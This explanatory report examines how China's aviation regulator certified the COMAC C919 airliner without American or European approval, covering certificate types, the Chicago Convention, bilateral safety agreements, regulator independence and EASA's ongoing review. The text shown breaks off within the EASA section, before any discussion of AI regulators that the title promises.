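# China's national certification of the COMAC C919 without American or European approval, and what it implies for national AI regulators

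## What is an aircraft certificate, and when must another country accept it?

The C919 is a single-aisle passenger jet in the class of the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, and the first Chinese-designed mainline jet to enter regular airline service. The Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), a state-owned company in Shanghai, makes it. According to Global Times' *China's homegrown C919 to launch first international commercial route* (2026), airlines can fit between 158 and 192 seats in the basic model, which can fly at least 4,075 kilometres and at most 5,555. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) approved the design on 29 September 2022. The C919 carried its first paying passengers in May 2023 and had made more than 42,000 commercial flights by the end of April 2026. Neither the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)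 has approved it, and EASA's review is unfinished.

China has certified the C919, which its own state-owned industry built, but American and European regulators have not. Governments that oversee their own developers of advanced AI could end up in a similar position, with a domestic approval that no other country has to accept. The comparison depends on what kind of certificate China issued, because "certified" can refer to at least four different documents, and international law does not treat them all the same way.

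### From a design to a paying passenger

A type certificate is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets its airworthiness requirements. It concerns drawings, analyses, test reports and manuals, not any particular aircraft. The first type certificate comes from the State of Design, the country responsible for the organisation that designed the aircraft. That country must also address safety problems with the design for as long as the fleet flies. If C919s start to develop cracks or faulty sensors, the CAAC has to decide what operators must do and tell the other countries that have the type on their registers.

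The production certificate concerns the factory. The regulator examines the manufacturer's quality system, which is meant to ensure that the hundredth aircraft matches the approved design as closely as the first.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that the aircraft with that serial number conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The country where the aircraft is registered (the State of Registry) issues this certificate. The airline also needs an operating certificate covering its crews, maintenance and procedures, because even a sound aircraft is unsafe if its pilots are badly trained.

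The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for civil aviation, divides the work in the same way. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) has separate guidance for the State of Design, the State of Manufacture, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator. When Air China flies a C919 from Beijing to Shanghai, China fills all four roles, and no foreign authority has to approve the aircraft as a whole. Foreign acceptance matters only when an aircraft crosses a border or joins a foreign register.

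### What the design has to meet

Large airliners must meet a long code of requirements, which is Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations in the United States, CS-25 in Europe and CCAR-25 in China. The three codes share most of their text because the Europeans and the Chinese modelled theirs on the American one. The numbering still reflects this, and FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), the working rules for approvals between the United States and China, cites American and Chinese parts side by side under the same numbers. The wording under a shared number can still differ, and the procedures let each authority list the differences that could force a change to the design.

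An aircraft must comply with its certification basis, the exact list of requirements for its design, rather than with "Part 25" in general. The regulator starts from the code as it stood when the manufacturer applied, which matters because the code keeps changing during the many years an airliner programme runs. It may then grant an exemption from a requirement, or agree that some other feature gives an equivalent level of safety. If the design has a feature that the code's drafters did not anticipate, the regulator writes a special condition for it.

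Special conditions can cover cabin features as well as aircraft systems. When a company wanted to install large glass panels in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747-8, the regulator had no suitable rule for them, so FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) supplied one. A second set of FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) covers operation without normal electrical power in two Bombardier business jets, because their electrical and electronic systems were novel under the existing code.

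Two regulators can therefore start with nearly the same text and end up with different lists of requirements. Even if their lists are identical, they can disagree about which tests, analyses and assumptions are acceptable for showing compliance. A validating regulator probably has the most discretion to refuse when it judges that evidence.

### Why software evidence has to be made along the way

Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the requirement, but they cannot show that software is reliable enough by testing alone. For systems whose failure could destroy the aircraft, regulators want failure to be "extremely improbable", which by convention means about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take roughly 274 years to fly that many hours, and a change to the code would restart the count.

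Regulators ask instead for development assurance, which is evidence that a disciplined process produced the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and Europe uses as ED-12C. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A they must show, among other things, that the code traces back to written requirements and that someone other than the author checked the critical steps. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

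Much of this evidence exists only if people create it during development. A review of the requirements is most useful before anyone has written code, when reviewers can still catch a mistake in what the program is meant to do. A company that skips the review can write the documents afterwards, and some have to, but it will then tend to describe the existing program, including its errors. Redoing the work properly is slow and expensive.

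This method assumes that a good process will deliver the required safety. Nobody has derived the once-in-a-billion figure from the 71 objectives, so the case for the method rests on engineering judgement and a good record in service. The method also makes review harder for a foreign regulator that arrives late, because it can read the records but can no longer watch the work. The US–China procedures partly reflect this, since their "ideal scenario" for the fullest kind of foreign review is to run it alongside the original certification.

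### What the Chicago Convention requires

The basic law is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed at Chicago in December 1944. Under Article 1, each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Without a further rule, every country could therefore inspect and reject any visiting aircraft.

Under Article 31 of the Chicago Convention (FCDO, 1953), an aircraft may fly internationally only with a certificate of airworthiness that its State of Registry has either issued itself or "rendered valid". Under Article 33, other states must recognise that certificate as valid if the requirements behind it meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Those standards are in Annex 8 to the Convention, *Airworthiness of Aircraft*, now in its thirteenth edition (ICAO, 2022).

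The duty is strong, but it covers only the certificate of airworthiness, the document for a single aircraft, and is owed to the State of Registry. Neither article mentions type certificates. A country that must let a Chinese-registered C919 land has not committed to registering one itself, letting its own airlines fly it, or agreeing with the CAAC about the design.

The Convention has a procedure for aircraft that fall short of international standards. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other states (Article 38). If an aircraft failed to meet an airworthiness standard when its regulator certified it, its certificate must list all the failings (Article 39). Such an aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission, and an importing country may decide whether to register it (Article 40). If a visiting aircraft's certificate lists no failings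 and comes from a state that meets the minimum standards, Article 33 gives the host country no general right to re-examine the aircraft's design.

States agree to accept each other's certificates because Annex 8 requires a State of Registry to have satisfactory evidence that a design meets appropriate requirements before it issues a certificate of airworthiness. That state checks the design once, at registration, and is responsible for the result, and the other states rely on its check. A country therefore has reason to be careful about which foreign designs it registers, because the other states must accept the certificates it issues.

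### How a country takes a foreign design onto its register

A State of Registry can get its evidence about the design in three ways, according to *Airworthiness Considerations in Conformity with DOC 9760 Requirements*, a summary of the ICAO manual by the training firm Sofema Online. It can carry out the full certification itself, but few countries have the engineers for that. It can validate the State of Design's certification, which means issuing its own approval while relying on the first regulator's work to an agreed extent and concentrating on the differences between the two systems. Or it can use type acceptance, a lighter approval based mainly on another regulator's certificate.

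The FAA validates foreign designs, and its internal order on the subject, FAA (2017), calls the American certificates issued for them "validated" to distinguish them from domestic ones. Small registries mostly use a lighter process. The Isle of Man Government recognises foreign type certificates by "direct acceptance", with no design review or technical validation of its own. In Britain's 2007 rules for its overseas territories, the article headed *Type Acceptance Certificate* lets a governor issue that document on the basis of another state's type certificate, and no aircraft of the type can get a certificate of airworthiness there without it. Nigeria's regulator also has a standing procedure, set out in NCAA's *acceptance of aircraft type certificates issued by other states* (2023).

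ICAO allows for this reliance. Its manual advises states that lack the money or staff for a full airworthiness organisation to make an agreement with another state or hire experienced inspectors, but not to make their own rules any less strict. When a state accepts a certificate with little checking of its own, the value of that acceptance therefore depends almost entirely on who issued the certificate.

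### The agreement between China and the United States

Large aviation countries usually settle the terms of validation in a bilateral aviation safety agreement, which sets out at treaty level how far two authorities will rely on each other's certificates and findings. China and the United States signed theirs in Washington on 20 October 2005. The text published by the FAA commits the two sides to rather little. They agree "to facilitate acceptance" of each other's airworthiness approvals. Their regulators are to study each other's systems and write procedures for reliance only if they find the systems sufficiently equivalent or compatible. Either side can end the agreement with sixty days' notice.

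*U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (Lynch, 2017) reported the procedures for aircraft design as the follow-through on the 2005 commitment, twelve years later. Under these procedures, if the CAAC finds that something complies with American rules, its finding is as valid as one by the FAA. Acceptance is easy mostly for small items. Minor design changes, many replacement parts and repair data need no application to pass from one system to the other. A design change that touches none of a list of fifteen "safety elements" gets a purely administrative approval within 35 working days of a complete application and payment.

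A new airliner gets neither of these. It has to go through technical validation, which for the C919 would run roughly as follows.

1. COMAC applies through the CAAC. The CAAC forwards the Chinese certificate, the certification basis, a compliance checklist and information on American market interest. (The two authorities do not normally validate a product that nobody in the importing country has shown an interest in.)
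2. The FAA acknowledges the application within ten working days and has thirty to confirm the type of review and ask for whatever is missing.
3. FAA engineers familiarise themselves with the design and set an American certification basis. This is the American code as it stood when COMAC applied to the CAAC, plus any additional conditions.
4. The FAA writes a work plan that fixes what it will look at itself, and how closely. For the rest it should rely on Chinese findings as far as possible.
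5. It works through the plan, putting unresolved questions into "issue papers" to which the CAAC and COMAC can respond. For a new type it normally flies the aircraft too.
6. Once satisfied, the FAA asks the CAAC for a written statement that the aircraft complies with the American certification basis, and then issues its own type certificate.

The scope of the work plan depends on whether China has submitted a product of that kind before. If it has not, the FAA may carry out a full technical validation, with no preset limits on what it examines. On later projects, the FAA must justify its involvement by citing one of the safety elements, which include a list of subjects where it does not yet have enough confidence in the CAAC.

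That list roughly shows how far trust had come in November 2017. For large airliners, FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) covers every section of the code on flight performance, handling and wiring. It also covers all but five of the sections on equipment, the part containing the system-safety rule behind most software evidence. Structures did best, with only eleven sections listed. Even a "limited" review of a Chinese airliner would therefore have been broad. The list predates the C919's certificate, and under the procedures it should shrink as the CAAC builds a record of reliable findings.

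The FAA keeps control of the decision throughout. If the two sides interpret an American rule differently, the American interpretation prevails. Disagreements go from local managers to the two authorities' senior officials, with no arbitrator above them. There is also no deadline. FAA (2018), a set of plain-language answers for manufacturers, gives no estimate of how long technical validation takes because the time varies with the scope and depth of the review. Even after validation, the FAA alone makes the final decision on safety measures for aircraft on the American register.

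### The agreement between China and the European Union

The European agreement is worded more firmly. The two sides signed it in Brussels on 20 May 2019 (Council of the European Union, *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety*, 2020, a later correction to the text), and it has been in force since 2020. The Americans agreed to facilitate acceptance, while Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018) commits each party to accept the other's findings and certificates. But they must do so "in accordance with the terms and conditions set out in the Annexes", and for type certificates those terms again amount to validation.

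Some of the terms do protect COMAC. EASA has to judge the aircraft against the European code as it stood on the effective date of the Chinese application, so it cannot hold a long programme to every later amendment. (Noise and emissions are an exception: the date that counts there is the date of the application to EASA.) When EASA sets special conditions or exemptions, it may not be more demanding than it would be towards a similar European product. And it must issue its certificate once four conditions hold:

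- the CAAC has issued its own certificate;
- the CAAC certifies that the aircraft meets the European certification basis;
- the applicant has met the administrative requirements;
- the parties have resolved every issue that came up during EASA's review.

The last of these removes much of the obligation that "must" implies, because EASA decides what issues to raise and can withhold its certificate until they are answered. For the first validation in a product category, the agreement expressly provides for special scrutiny, in particular of the certifying authority's "processes and methods", so EASA would be examining the CAAC as well as the aircraft. In effect, the agreement gives China a right to a fair procedure but does not guarantee that EASA will approve the aircraft.

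The parties are also less equal than the common text suggests. Both agreed that their reliance on each other would differ during a transitional period, and the annex has China relying more on Europe. China automatically accepts major repairs approved in Europe, along with major design changes that do not count as "significant", while Europe puts the Chinese equivalents through validation. China also accepts the flight manual and several other documents for a European type without review, and the annex lists no such concession for a Chinese type. This is much what one would expect, since the European authority has decades of experience certifying airliners and the Chinese one is newer.

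Under Article 5 of the agreement, either party can set the level of safety it considers appropriate and act at once against a product it has reason to think unsafe. It must explain the action in writing within fifteen working days, and the other party cannot treat the action as a breach. If one party fails to meet its obligations, the other can suspend acceptance after consultations and thirty days' notice. Either party can end the whole agreement with six months' notice.

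### From Beijing to Ulaanbaatar

On 12 August 2026 an Air China C919 flew from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, on the model's first scheduled international passenger service. Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 aircraft completes 1st int'l commercial flight* (2026) presented the flight as proof that the aircraft had passed verification of "bilateral international civil aviation operating standards". The flight did not require Mongolia to approve the aircraft's design, and Xinhua did not report any such approval. Suppose instead that a Mongolian airline wanted its own C919.

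| Document | Air China's C919 flies to Ulaanbaatar | A Mongolian airline registers a C919 |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The CAAC's is enough | The CAAC's, plus Mongolia's own acceptance or validation |
| Production certificate | The CAAC's | The CAAC's |
| Certificate of airworthiness | China issues it and Mongolia must recognise it (Article 33) | Mongolia issues it and other states must recognise it |
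| Operating certificate | China's, plus Mongolian permission for the route | Mongolia's |

Permission to fly a route is separate from airworthiness. The Convention gives aircraft a general right of entry only for non-scheduled flights, so an airline needs the host country's consent to run a scheduled service. States negotiate these rights route by route, and a host that disliked an aircraft could presumably raise obstacles in those negotiations. But it could not properly claim that the Chinese certificate of airworthiness was invalid unless it argued that China's requirements fall below the ICAO minimum.

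The Mongolian airline would need its own regulator to be satisfied with the design. The regulator could accept the Chinese type certificate more or less directly, as the Isle of Man does with foreign certificates, or ask for a technical review. Neither route would legally require any action by the FAA or EASA.

The same reasoning applies in Europe. The Convention does not bar a Chinese-registered C919 from landing there without an EASA certificate, although European law requires foreign airlines to hold a safety authorisation. This has little practical effect at present, because no EU capital lies within 5,555 kilometres of Beijing. The missing certificate does prevent European airlines, which would be the buyers, from putting a C919 on a European register.

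## How did China certify the C919, and how independent was its regulator?

A country that registers a C919 relies on work that the CAAC did between 2010 and 2022. COMAC and the Chinese authorities have published an outline of that work and a few numbers. The test reports and analyses stay with the manufacturer and the regulator, as they largely do for Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Outsiders therefore have to judge the certificate mostly by how the CAAC did the work and whom it answers to.

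### From a cabinet decision to an application

The C919 began as a government project in February 2007, when the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that the country needed a large jetliner, according to Aboulafia (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The State Council expected the first delivery in 2020, and planners later brought that forward to 2016. In May 2008 the programme received launch approval and the government created COMAC to run it. COMAC announced the aircraft's name in January 2009 and that December chose an engine from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The CAAC, China's aviation regulator, started its formal airworthiness review on 18 April 2011, according to *C919领证之路* (2022), a timeline of the programme in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly.

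COMAC had applied for the type certificate the year before. Zhao (2024) describes the application from the company's side in *Airworthiness engineering and practices of COMAC C919 airplane*. COMAC wrote one certification plan for the whole aircraft and 65 more for its systems. Each plan set out how the company meant to show compliance, and the CAAC had to agree to it.

When teams work system by system, they can miss requirements that apply to several systems. A rule on lightning, for example, concerns the wiring, the fuel tanks and the flight controls, and each team could assume that another had dealt with it. Late in the process, COMAC's engineers therefore went back through the certification basis section by section and recorded the evidence for each section in a checklist. Zhao does not give the number of compliance findings.

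The C919 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, which means computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The computers also keep the aircraft within set limits on speed, pitch, bank, load and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The CAAC wrote special conditions for these protections, and COMAC had to demonstrate the protections in flight.

The other feature was the composite tail, because COMAC had never used composites in a main structure before. Its engineers followed the FAA's guidance on composite structures, testing small samples first and then larger and larger pieces.

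COMAC followed DO-178B for the C919's software, although DO-178C has since replaced it. This is unsurprising, since COMAC applied for certification a year before DO-178C came out, but a foreign reviewer would find the evidence organised around the older standard.

Accounts differ on which revision of the Chinese airworthiness code applied. Ji (2022), in *Receiving type certification, the first C919 large passenger aircraft to be delivered*, names the third revision, while Zhao cites the fourth when discussing system safety. Such details can change the requirements a design must meet. A later text of the code, the Ministry of Transport's *运输类飞机适航标准* (2016), includes rules for twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any diversion airport. A manufacturer can skip three requirements, on fuel pressure, low-fuel warnings and oil tanks, if it applied before 17 April 2016 and wants approval to fly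 no more than 180 minutes from a diversion airport. COMAC's 2010 application would qualify.

### The test campaign

The first C919 left the assembly hall in November 2015 and flew on 5 May 2017. COMAC then planned 729 test projects and 4,200 flight hours, according to China Daily's *Thousands of test hours on C919 jet needed before OK* (2017). It used six aircraft for the tests, flying mainly from Yanliang, Nanchang and Dongying.

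In November 2020 the CAAC issued its type inspection authorisation, the stage at which the manufacturer freezes the design and official certification flights can begin. Published figures for the hours flown by then differ widely. Aerospace Testing International reported more than 4,200. *China's COMAC*, a December 2020 analysis by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the total at about 130 hours over some 30 flights.

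The larger figure matches what COMAC had planned for the entire campaign, so the magazine may have reported the planned total as the actual one. The smaller figure looks low for six aircraft over three and a half years. When the first aircraft was ready for delivery, Xinmin Evening News (2022) gave only "several thousand" hours, covering hundreds of flight-test subjects and more than a thousand test items.

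In December 2021, Yang Zhenmei, a senior CAAC certification official, told reporters that the C919 had completed 34 of 276 planned certification tests, according to a Reuters report repeated by Aviacionaldia (2021). COMAC had been aiming for a certificate by the end of that month. All six aircraft had finished their test flights by 19 July 2022, according to CGTN (2022), China's English-language state broadcaster.

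Unless the plan shrank, the programme therefore completed about 240 tests in the nine months before the certificate, after 34 in the previous thirteen. The testing may have been rushed, or the official tests may have bunched at the end because manufacturers usually fly a test themselves before repeating it for the regulator. A raw count also gives a brief check the same weight as a long series of stalls. Dates for the individual tests would settle whether the testing was rushed.

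### Special conditions, exemptions and the certificate

On 9 August 2022, three weeks after the last test flights, the CAAC asked for public comments on dozens of documents setting out special conditions for the C919. The conditions covered subjects such as flight envelope protection and flight in icing (*Chinese commercial jet nears operation*, Reuters via RTHK, 2022). The CAAC also proposed to exempt the aircraft from some airworthiness requirements (Zhu, *CAAC seeks opinions on C919 exemptions*, 2022). The public had 15 working days to respond.

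The order of events looks odd, since the tests are supposed to check compliance with the special conditions. Presumably COMAC and the CAAC had worked from agreed drafts for years. Zhao writes that the company considered the certification basis from the concept phase onwards. But comments that arrive after flight testing can hardly change the aircraft, so the consultation did more to inform the public than to check the design. New Western jets also need special conditions, so the dozens of documents do not indicate a weak design.

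The CAAC issued the type certificate on 29 September 2022. Some press reports date it to 2023, when passenger service began. When China's State Council announced the certificate, it mentioned neither the exemptions nor any operating limits.

The remaining approvals followed quickly. The CAAC's East China office issued the production certificate on 29 November, according to Beijing Review's *China's C919 jet obtains approval for production* (2022). In the same month the CAAC completed its evaluation of the training course for C919 pilots. On 9 December it issued an airworthiness certificate for the first production aircraft, and COMAC delivered it to China Eastern Airlines. The airline began 100 hours of verification flights on 26 December, according to China Daily's *First C919 kicks off 100-hour verification flight* (2022). It carried its first paying passengers the following May.

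### Who owns the manufacturer

The Chinese state owns COMAC. SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's shares in large companies, owns about half of it, according to ITIF's *COMAC*. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that wants Western governments to stop their airlines from buying COMAC aircraft.) Other state-owned companies own the rest, including AVIC, a military and civil aircraft group that supplied much of COMAC's original staff, technology and factories.

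How much the state has spent on COMAC is harder to establish. The figure most often quoted is $72 billion, and ITIF describes all of it as subsidies. It comes from CSIS, where Kennedy built it up from these parts:

| Source of money | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Capital from the founding shareholders | 19 |
| Financing from financial institutions, as reported by late 2016 | 253.5 |
| Bonds issued by late 2016, most of them probably held by state bodies | 55.5 |
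| Direct subsidies that COMAC itself reported | 0.5 |
| **Identified total** | **328.5 (about $49 billion)** |
| Further loans and bonds up to 2020, if borrowing continued at the same pace | 155 (about $23 billion) |

Only the direct subsidies, less than 0.2 percent of the identified total, are clearly gifts. COMAC has to repay the loans and bonds, at least on paper, so the subsidy in them is only the discount from what a commercial lender would have charged. Outsiders cannot calculate that discount from COMAC's opaque accounts. Nearly a third of the $72 billion is extrapolation, but Kennedy also left out cheap land, tax breaks and unreported research grants. The $72 billion is best read as a rough estimate of state-linked finance up to 2020, because Kennedy did not show that all of it was subsidy.

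Who stood to lose the money probably matters more to the regulator's independence than the exact sum. If the C919 had failed certification, state companies and state banks would have borne the loss, and the CAAC is part of the same government.

### Who appoints whom

The State Council appoints the head of the CAAC and oversees SASAC, which appoints the chief executives of China's three largest airlines, Air China, China Eastern and China Southern. ITIF reports that the Communist Party's Central Organization Department has to approve those appointments. The three airlines are COMAC's main customers, and their executives' careers depend partly on how well they serve the government's strategic goals.

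The manufacturer, its biggest buyers and its regulator all have the same superiors, who openly wanted the C919 to succeed. At the type certificate ceremony, a member of the State Council read out congratulations from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Vice-Premier Liu He, who also attended, called for good use of China's huge domestic market.

None of this proves that anyone pressured the CAAC's engineers, and the ceremony took place after they had made their decision. But anyone at the CAAC who wanted to refuse the certificate would have been blocking a project that the country's leaders had backed for fifteen years, with no outside authority to support them.

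### A regulator with commercial powers

Besides supervising safety, the CAAC draws up development plans for the industry and approves every aircraft purchase by a Chinese airline. ITIF, drawing on older research by Crane and colleagues, argues that this approval power lets the CAAC push airlines towards Chinese aircraft. Aboulafia goes further, saying that the government has ordered state-owned airlines to buy from COMAC. Both are critics of Chinese industrial policy, but the CAAC's power to approve purchases is a fact, however the CAAC uses it.

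That power matters for safety because airlines that can refuse a plane act as a check on its manufacturer, and airlines that have to take the C919 cannot do this. Aboulafia recalls that the American company McDonnell Douglas had 35 of its MD-80 airliners built in Shanghai in the 1980s and early 1990s, and that five of them had to go back to the United States because Chinese airlines refused to buy them.

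The CAAC's mixed duties also show in its more recent work on the C929, a wide-body airliner that COMAC is developing. ITIF reports that in April 2026 the CAAC signed agreements with the regulators of Hong Kong and Macau to speed up the aircraft's certification. The CAAC thereby publicly committed itself to speed, which is the manufacturer's goal, before seeing most of the evidence. The agreements could still be harmless, since extra engineers can shorten a review without weakening it.

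The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation until Congress removed that duty in 1996. The agency is still part of a government that wants Boeing to do well, but that government does not own Boeing, and the FAA does not approve airlines' purchases. EASA is an agency of the European Union with a board drawn from the member states and the European Commission, although France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus. Formal separation does not guarantee a strict review, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX showed, but it does mean that the regulator's superiors have less to lose if it refuses to certify an aircraft.

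COMAC also does some of the checking itself. According to Zhao, company engineers verify compliance data independently of the designers. Since certification, the company has also been able to approve minor design changes and general repairs, as Western manufacturers can. The arrangement depends on the regulator being willing to overrule the company when its engineers get something wrong.

### The missing report on flight 5735

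On 21 March 2022, six months before the CAAC certified the C919, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived from cruising altitude and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The CAAC, which regulates the airline, is also responsible for investigating the crash. In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents, partly because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes.

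Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the investigating state should publish a final report within twelve months if it can, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary. In March 2024 the CAAC reported that investigators had found no faults in the aircraft before take-off and that the staff involved were properly qualified, according to AP's *2 years on, still no answer to why a China Eastern Boeing*. That was its last update, according to The Star's *Plane crash still unsolved after four years* (2026), so the 2025 and 2026 anniversaries passed without one. By November 2026 China had not published a final report.

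The CAAC cited national security in refusing a public request for information, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. The official explanation was that disclosure "may endanger national security and social stability", according to *PRC's aerospace goals need a better path than their current actions*, a blog post by the American consultancy JDA Solutions.

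Some of the evidence still became public in 2026, when the NTSB released its own report on the flight recorder data after a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*. Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reported that the data showed the fuel supply to the engines was cut at 29,000 feet. That fits the theory that someone in the cockpit crashed the aircraft on purpose, which the Wall Street Journal had attributed to American officials in May 2022. The CAAC said at the time that speculation about the crash had "gravely misled the public", according to ThePrint. The fuel data alone cannot establish motive, and there is still no official cause.

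In November 2026 the chairman of the U.S. House committee on China released a report recommending that the FAA refuse to certify aircraft made in China (Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026)). China's failure to publish its report on flight 5735 was one of the reasons given, according to the German trade article *US-Ausschuss will in China gebaute Flugzeuge die Zulassung verweigern*.

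The missing report is weak evidence about the C919's design. The aircraft that crashed was an FAA-certified Boeing. If someone did cut off the fuel deliberately, the crash is not evidence of how well Chinese engineers check a flight-control system. Withholding an accident report also doesn't imply that anybody falsified test data.

Flight 5735 is better evidence about what happens after certification. A foreign regulator with C919s on its register would depend on the CAAC to report safety problems quickly and in full. Flight 5735 shows that Chinese authorities will hold back safety findings for years when they consider them politically sensitive, as a serious defect in the national airliner would be.

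Hiding a design defect, however, would be more dangerous than withholding a report on one person's deliberate act, because the defect would remain in a fleet that carries mostly Chinese passengers. The CAAC could also warn foreign regulators privately. A regulator considering whether to accept the C919 could look for hidden defects by asking for the CAAC's records of in-service problems and comparing them with what airlines have reported.

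### The case for the CAAC

The CAAC's requirements follow the American ones, and CSIS notes that its certification system does too. COMAC's methods for software, electronics and system safety come from the same American standards bodies that Western manufacturers use. These similarities rule out the suspicion that China simply set lower standards, but they don't show how strictly the CAAC's engineers judged the evidence.

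The schedule is also some evidence of the CAAC's independence. COMAC received the certificate twelve years after applying for it, and delivered the first aircraft about six years later than planned. In December 2021, with the company's target only weeks away, Yang told journalists that most of the certification tests were still to come. A regulator that simply approved whatever it was given would have had little reason to say so in public.

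But COMAC caused much of the delay itself. It had planned the first flight for 2014 but didn't make it until 2017, so about half of the delay came before flight testing could begin. American export rules then made its certification and production targets harder to meet. Certification can also take longer when both the manufacturer and the regulator are inexperienced. Airbus, by comparison, needed only about fifteen months from the A350's first flight to its European certificate. The CAAC's willingness to wait twelve years for COMAC therefore doesn't show that it was strict.

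The CAAC invited Hong Kong's aviation authority to take part in some of the work from 2012, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Welcome Commercial Aircraft Corporation ARJ21 and C919 Aircraft to Hong Kong*. Its staff joined more than 80 meetings of evaluation boards and working groups, the Hong Kong government says, and one of its flight experts spent two months in Shanghai on the pilot-training evaluation. Hong Kong has long experience with Boeing and Airbus fleets, so its help was useful, but this was not an independent review because Hong Kong is part of China. The activities the Hong Kong government lists from 2019 onwards also mostly concern crews, maintenance and cabin evacuation, rather than whether the flight-control software or the structure meets the code.

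China's airline safety record is good. Before flight 5735, its airlines had gone more than eleven years without a fatal crash of a passenger jet, while traffic grew enormously. The CAAC deserves credit for that as a supervisor of airlines, pilots and maintenance. But nearly all of those flights used aircraft that American or European regulators had certified first. When CSIS reviewed the CAAC's record in 2020, the only major Chinese-built airliner the CAAC had certified was the ARJ21, a regional jet that COMAC now sells as the C909.

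The C919's own accident record is still too short to establish how safe it is. If an aircraft type makes 42,000 flights without a fatal accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true fatal accident rate is below about one in 14,000 flights. Modern airliners have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, which is hundreds of times lower. The C919 may well be just as safe, but the fleet would have to fly for many more years to show it.

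The strongest argument for trusting the certificate is that China would suffer most from a bad one. For the C919's first three years in service, nearly all its passengers were on flights within China. If the design caused a crash, the government could not blame a foreign manufacturer or regulator, and the crash would also hurt the state airlines and every later COMAC aircraft. The government therefore has a reason to certify carefully even if the CAAC is not independent. If anything, that reason is stronger when one government owns the manufacturer and the airlines and runs the regulator.

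It protects better against an obviously dangerous aircraft than against a small loss of safety margin. If a rushed software review raised the risk of a fatal failure from one in a billion flight hours to one in fifty million, the C919 fleet could still fly for decades before an accident revealed the mistake. By then, the officials who signed the certificate would have retired, whereas further delay would have caused them trouble in 2022.

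## Why have Europe and the United States not approved the C919?

A second regulator reviewing the same evidence might find such a mistake before it caused an accident. EASA is still conducting a review like this. The FAA is not reviewing the aircraft, apparently because COMAC has not asked it to. The two approvals are missing for different reasons, although news reports tend to mention them together.

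### When the European review began

Published accounts put the start of EASA's review anywhere from 2017 to some time after April 2025. The earliest sign is a report in the trade magazine Aviation Week, evidently from 2017, that EASA was starting work on validating the C919's future Chinese certificate. The announcement came at a meeting in Shanghai, probably the first EASA–CAAC safety conference, which EASA's *Annual Activity Report 2017* (2018) dates to 27 and 28 April of that year. Europe and China were still negotiating their safety agreement, and EASA was working through a programme to build confidence in the CAAC. The annual report describes an application for another Chinese aircraft, the small Harbin Y12F turboprop, as the "track two project" of those negotiations, so the C919 was probably track one.

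Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting head, told Reuters in March 2024 that COMAC had sought European approval in 2019, but the pandemic put the plans on hold. He said COMAC restarted its bid in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026 (cited in Lim, 2024, *China’s homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while*). The 2019 date is plausible because Europe and China signed their safety agreement in May that year. AIN (2019) noted at the time that COMAC was still struggling to bring the C919 in line with international requirements.

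Other EASA statements don't quite match this account. A spokesperson said in October 2022 that the agency had been working on the validation "for years" in parallel with the CAAC, according to AviTrader (2022), so "on hold" may not have meant a complete stop. Tytgat's successor, Florian Guillermet, said in April 2025 that the joint work had begun four years earlier and had been particularly intensive for two of those years, according to Avioradar. Two years before April 2025 is roughly when COMAC restarted its bid, according to Tytgat.

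The outlier is ch-aviation, which reported from the same Guillermet interview that COMAC had not yet formally applied. Reuters' account of the interview does not include this claim, which is hard to reconcile with what Tytgat had said a year before. Guillermet may have meant a particular document. In Tytgat's account, which is the best available, preparatory contact began in about 2017, COMAC applied in 2019, and the process was interrupted and then restarted in November 2023.

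On that reading, the serious work has lasted about three years, rather than seven or nine. EASA also seems to have missed much of the CAAC's certification testing, which ran from November 2020 to September 2022. It now has to reconstruct from records what it might have observed directly. The late start has less effect on which rules EASA applies, because those depend mainly on when COMAC applied for certification in China.

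### Four steps and a wide estimate

EASA takes a large aircraft through four steps.

1. The manufacturer presents the design. EASA's specialists learn how it works and set the certification basis.
2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show compliance with each requirement, and EASA decides which of those demonstrations it will check itself.
3. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance through analyses, ground tests and flights, and EASA examines the results. This is normally the longest step.
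4. EASA closes the remaining questions and issues the certificate.

In a validation, the manufacturer has already gone through step three with its own regulator. EASA can accept some of those results, re-examine others and ask to repeat the tests that concern it most.

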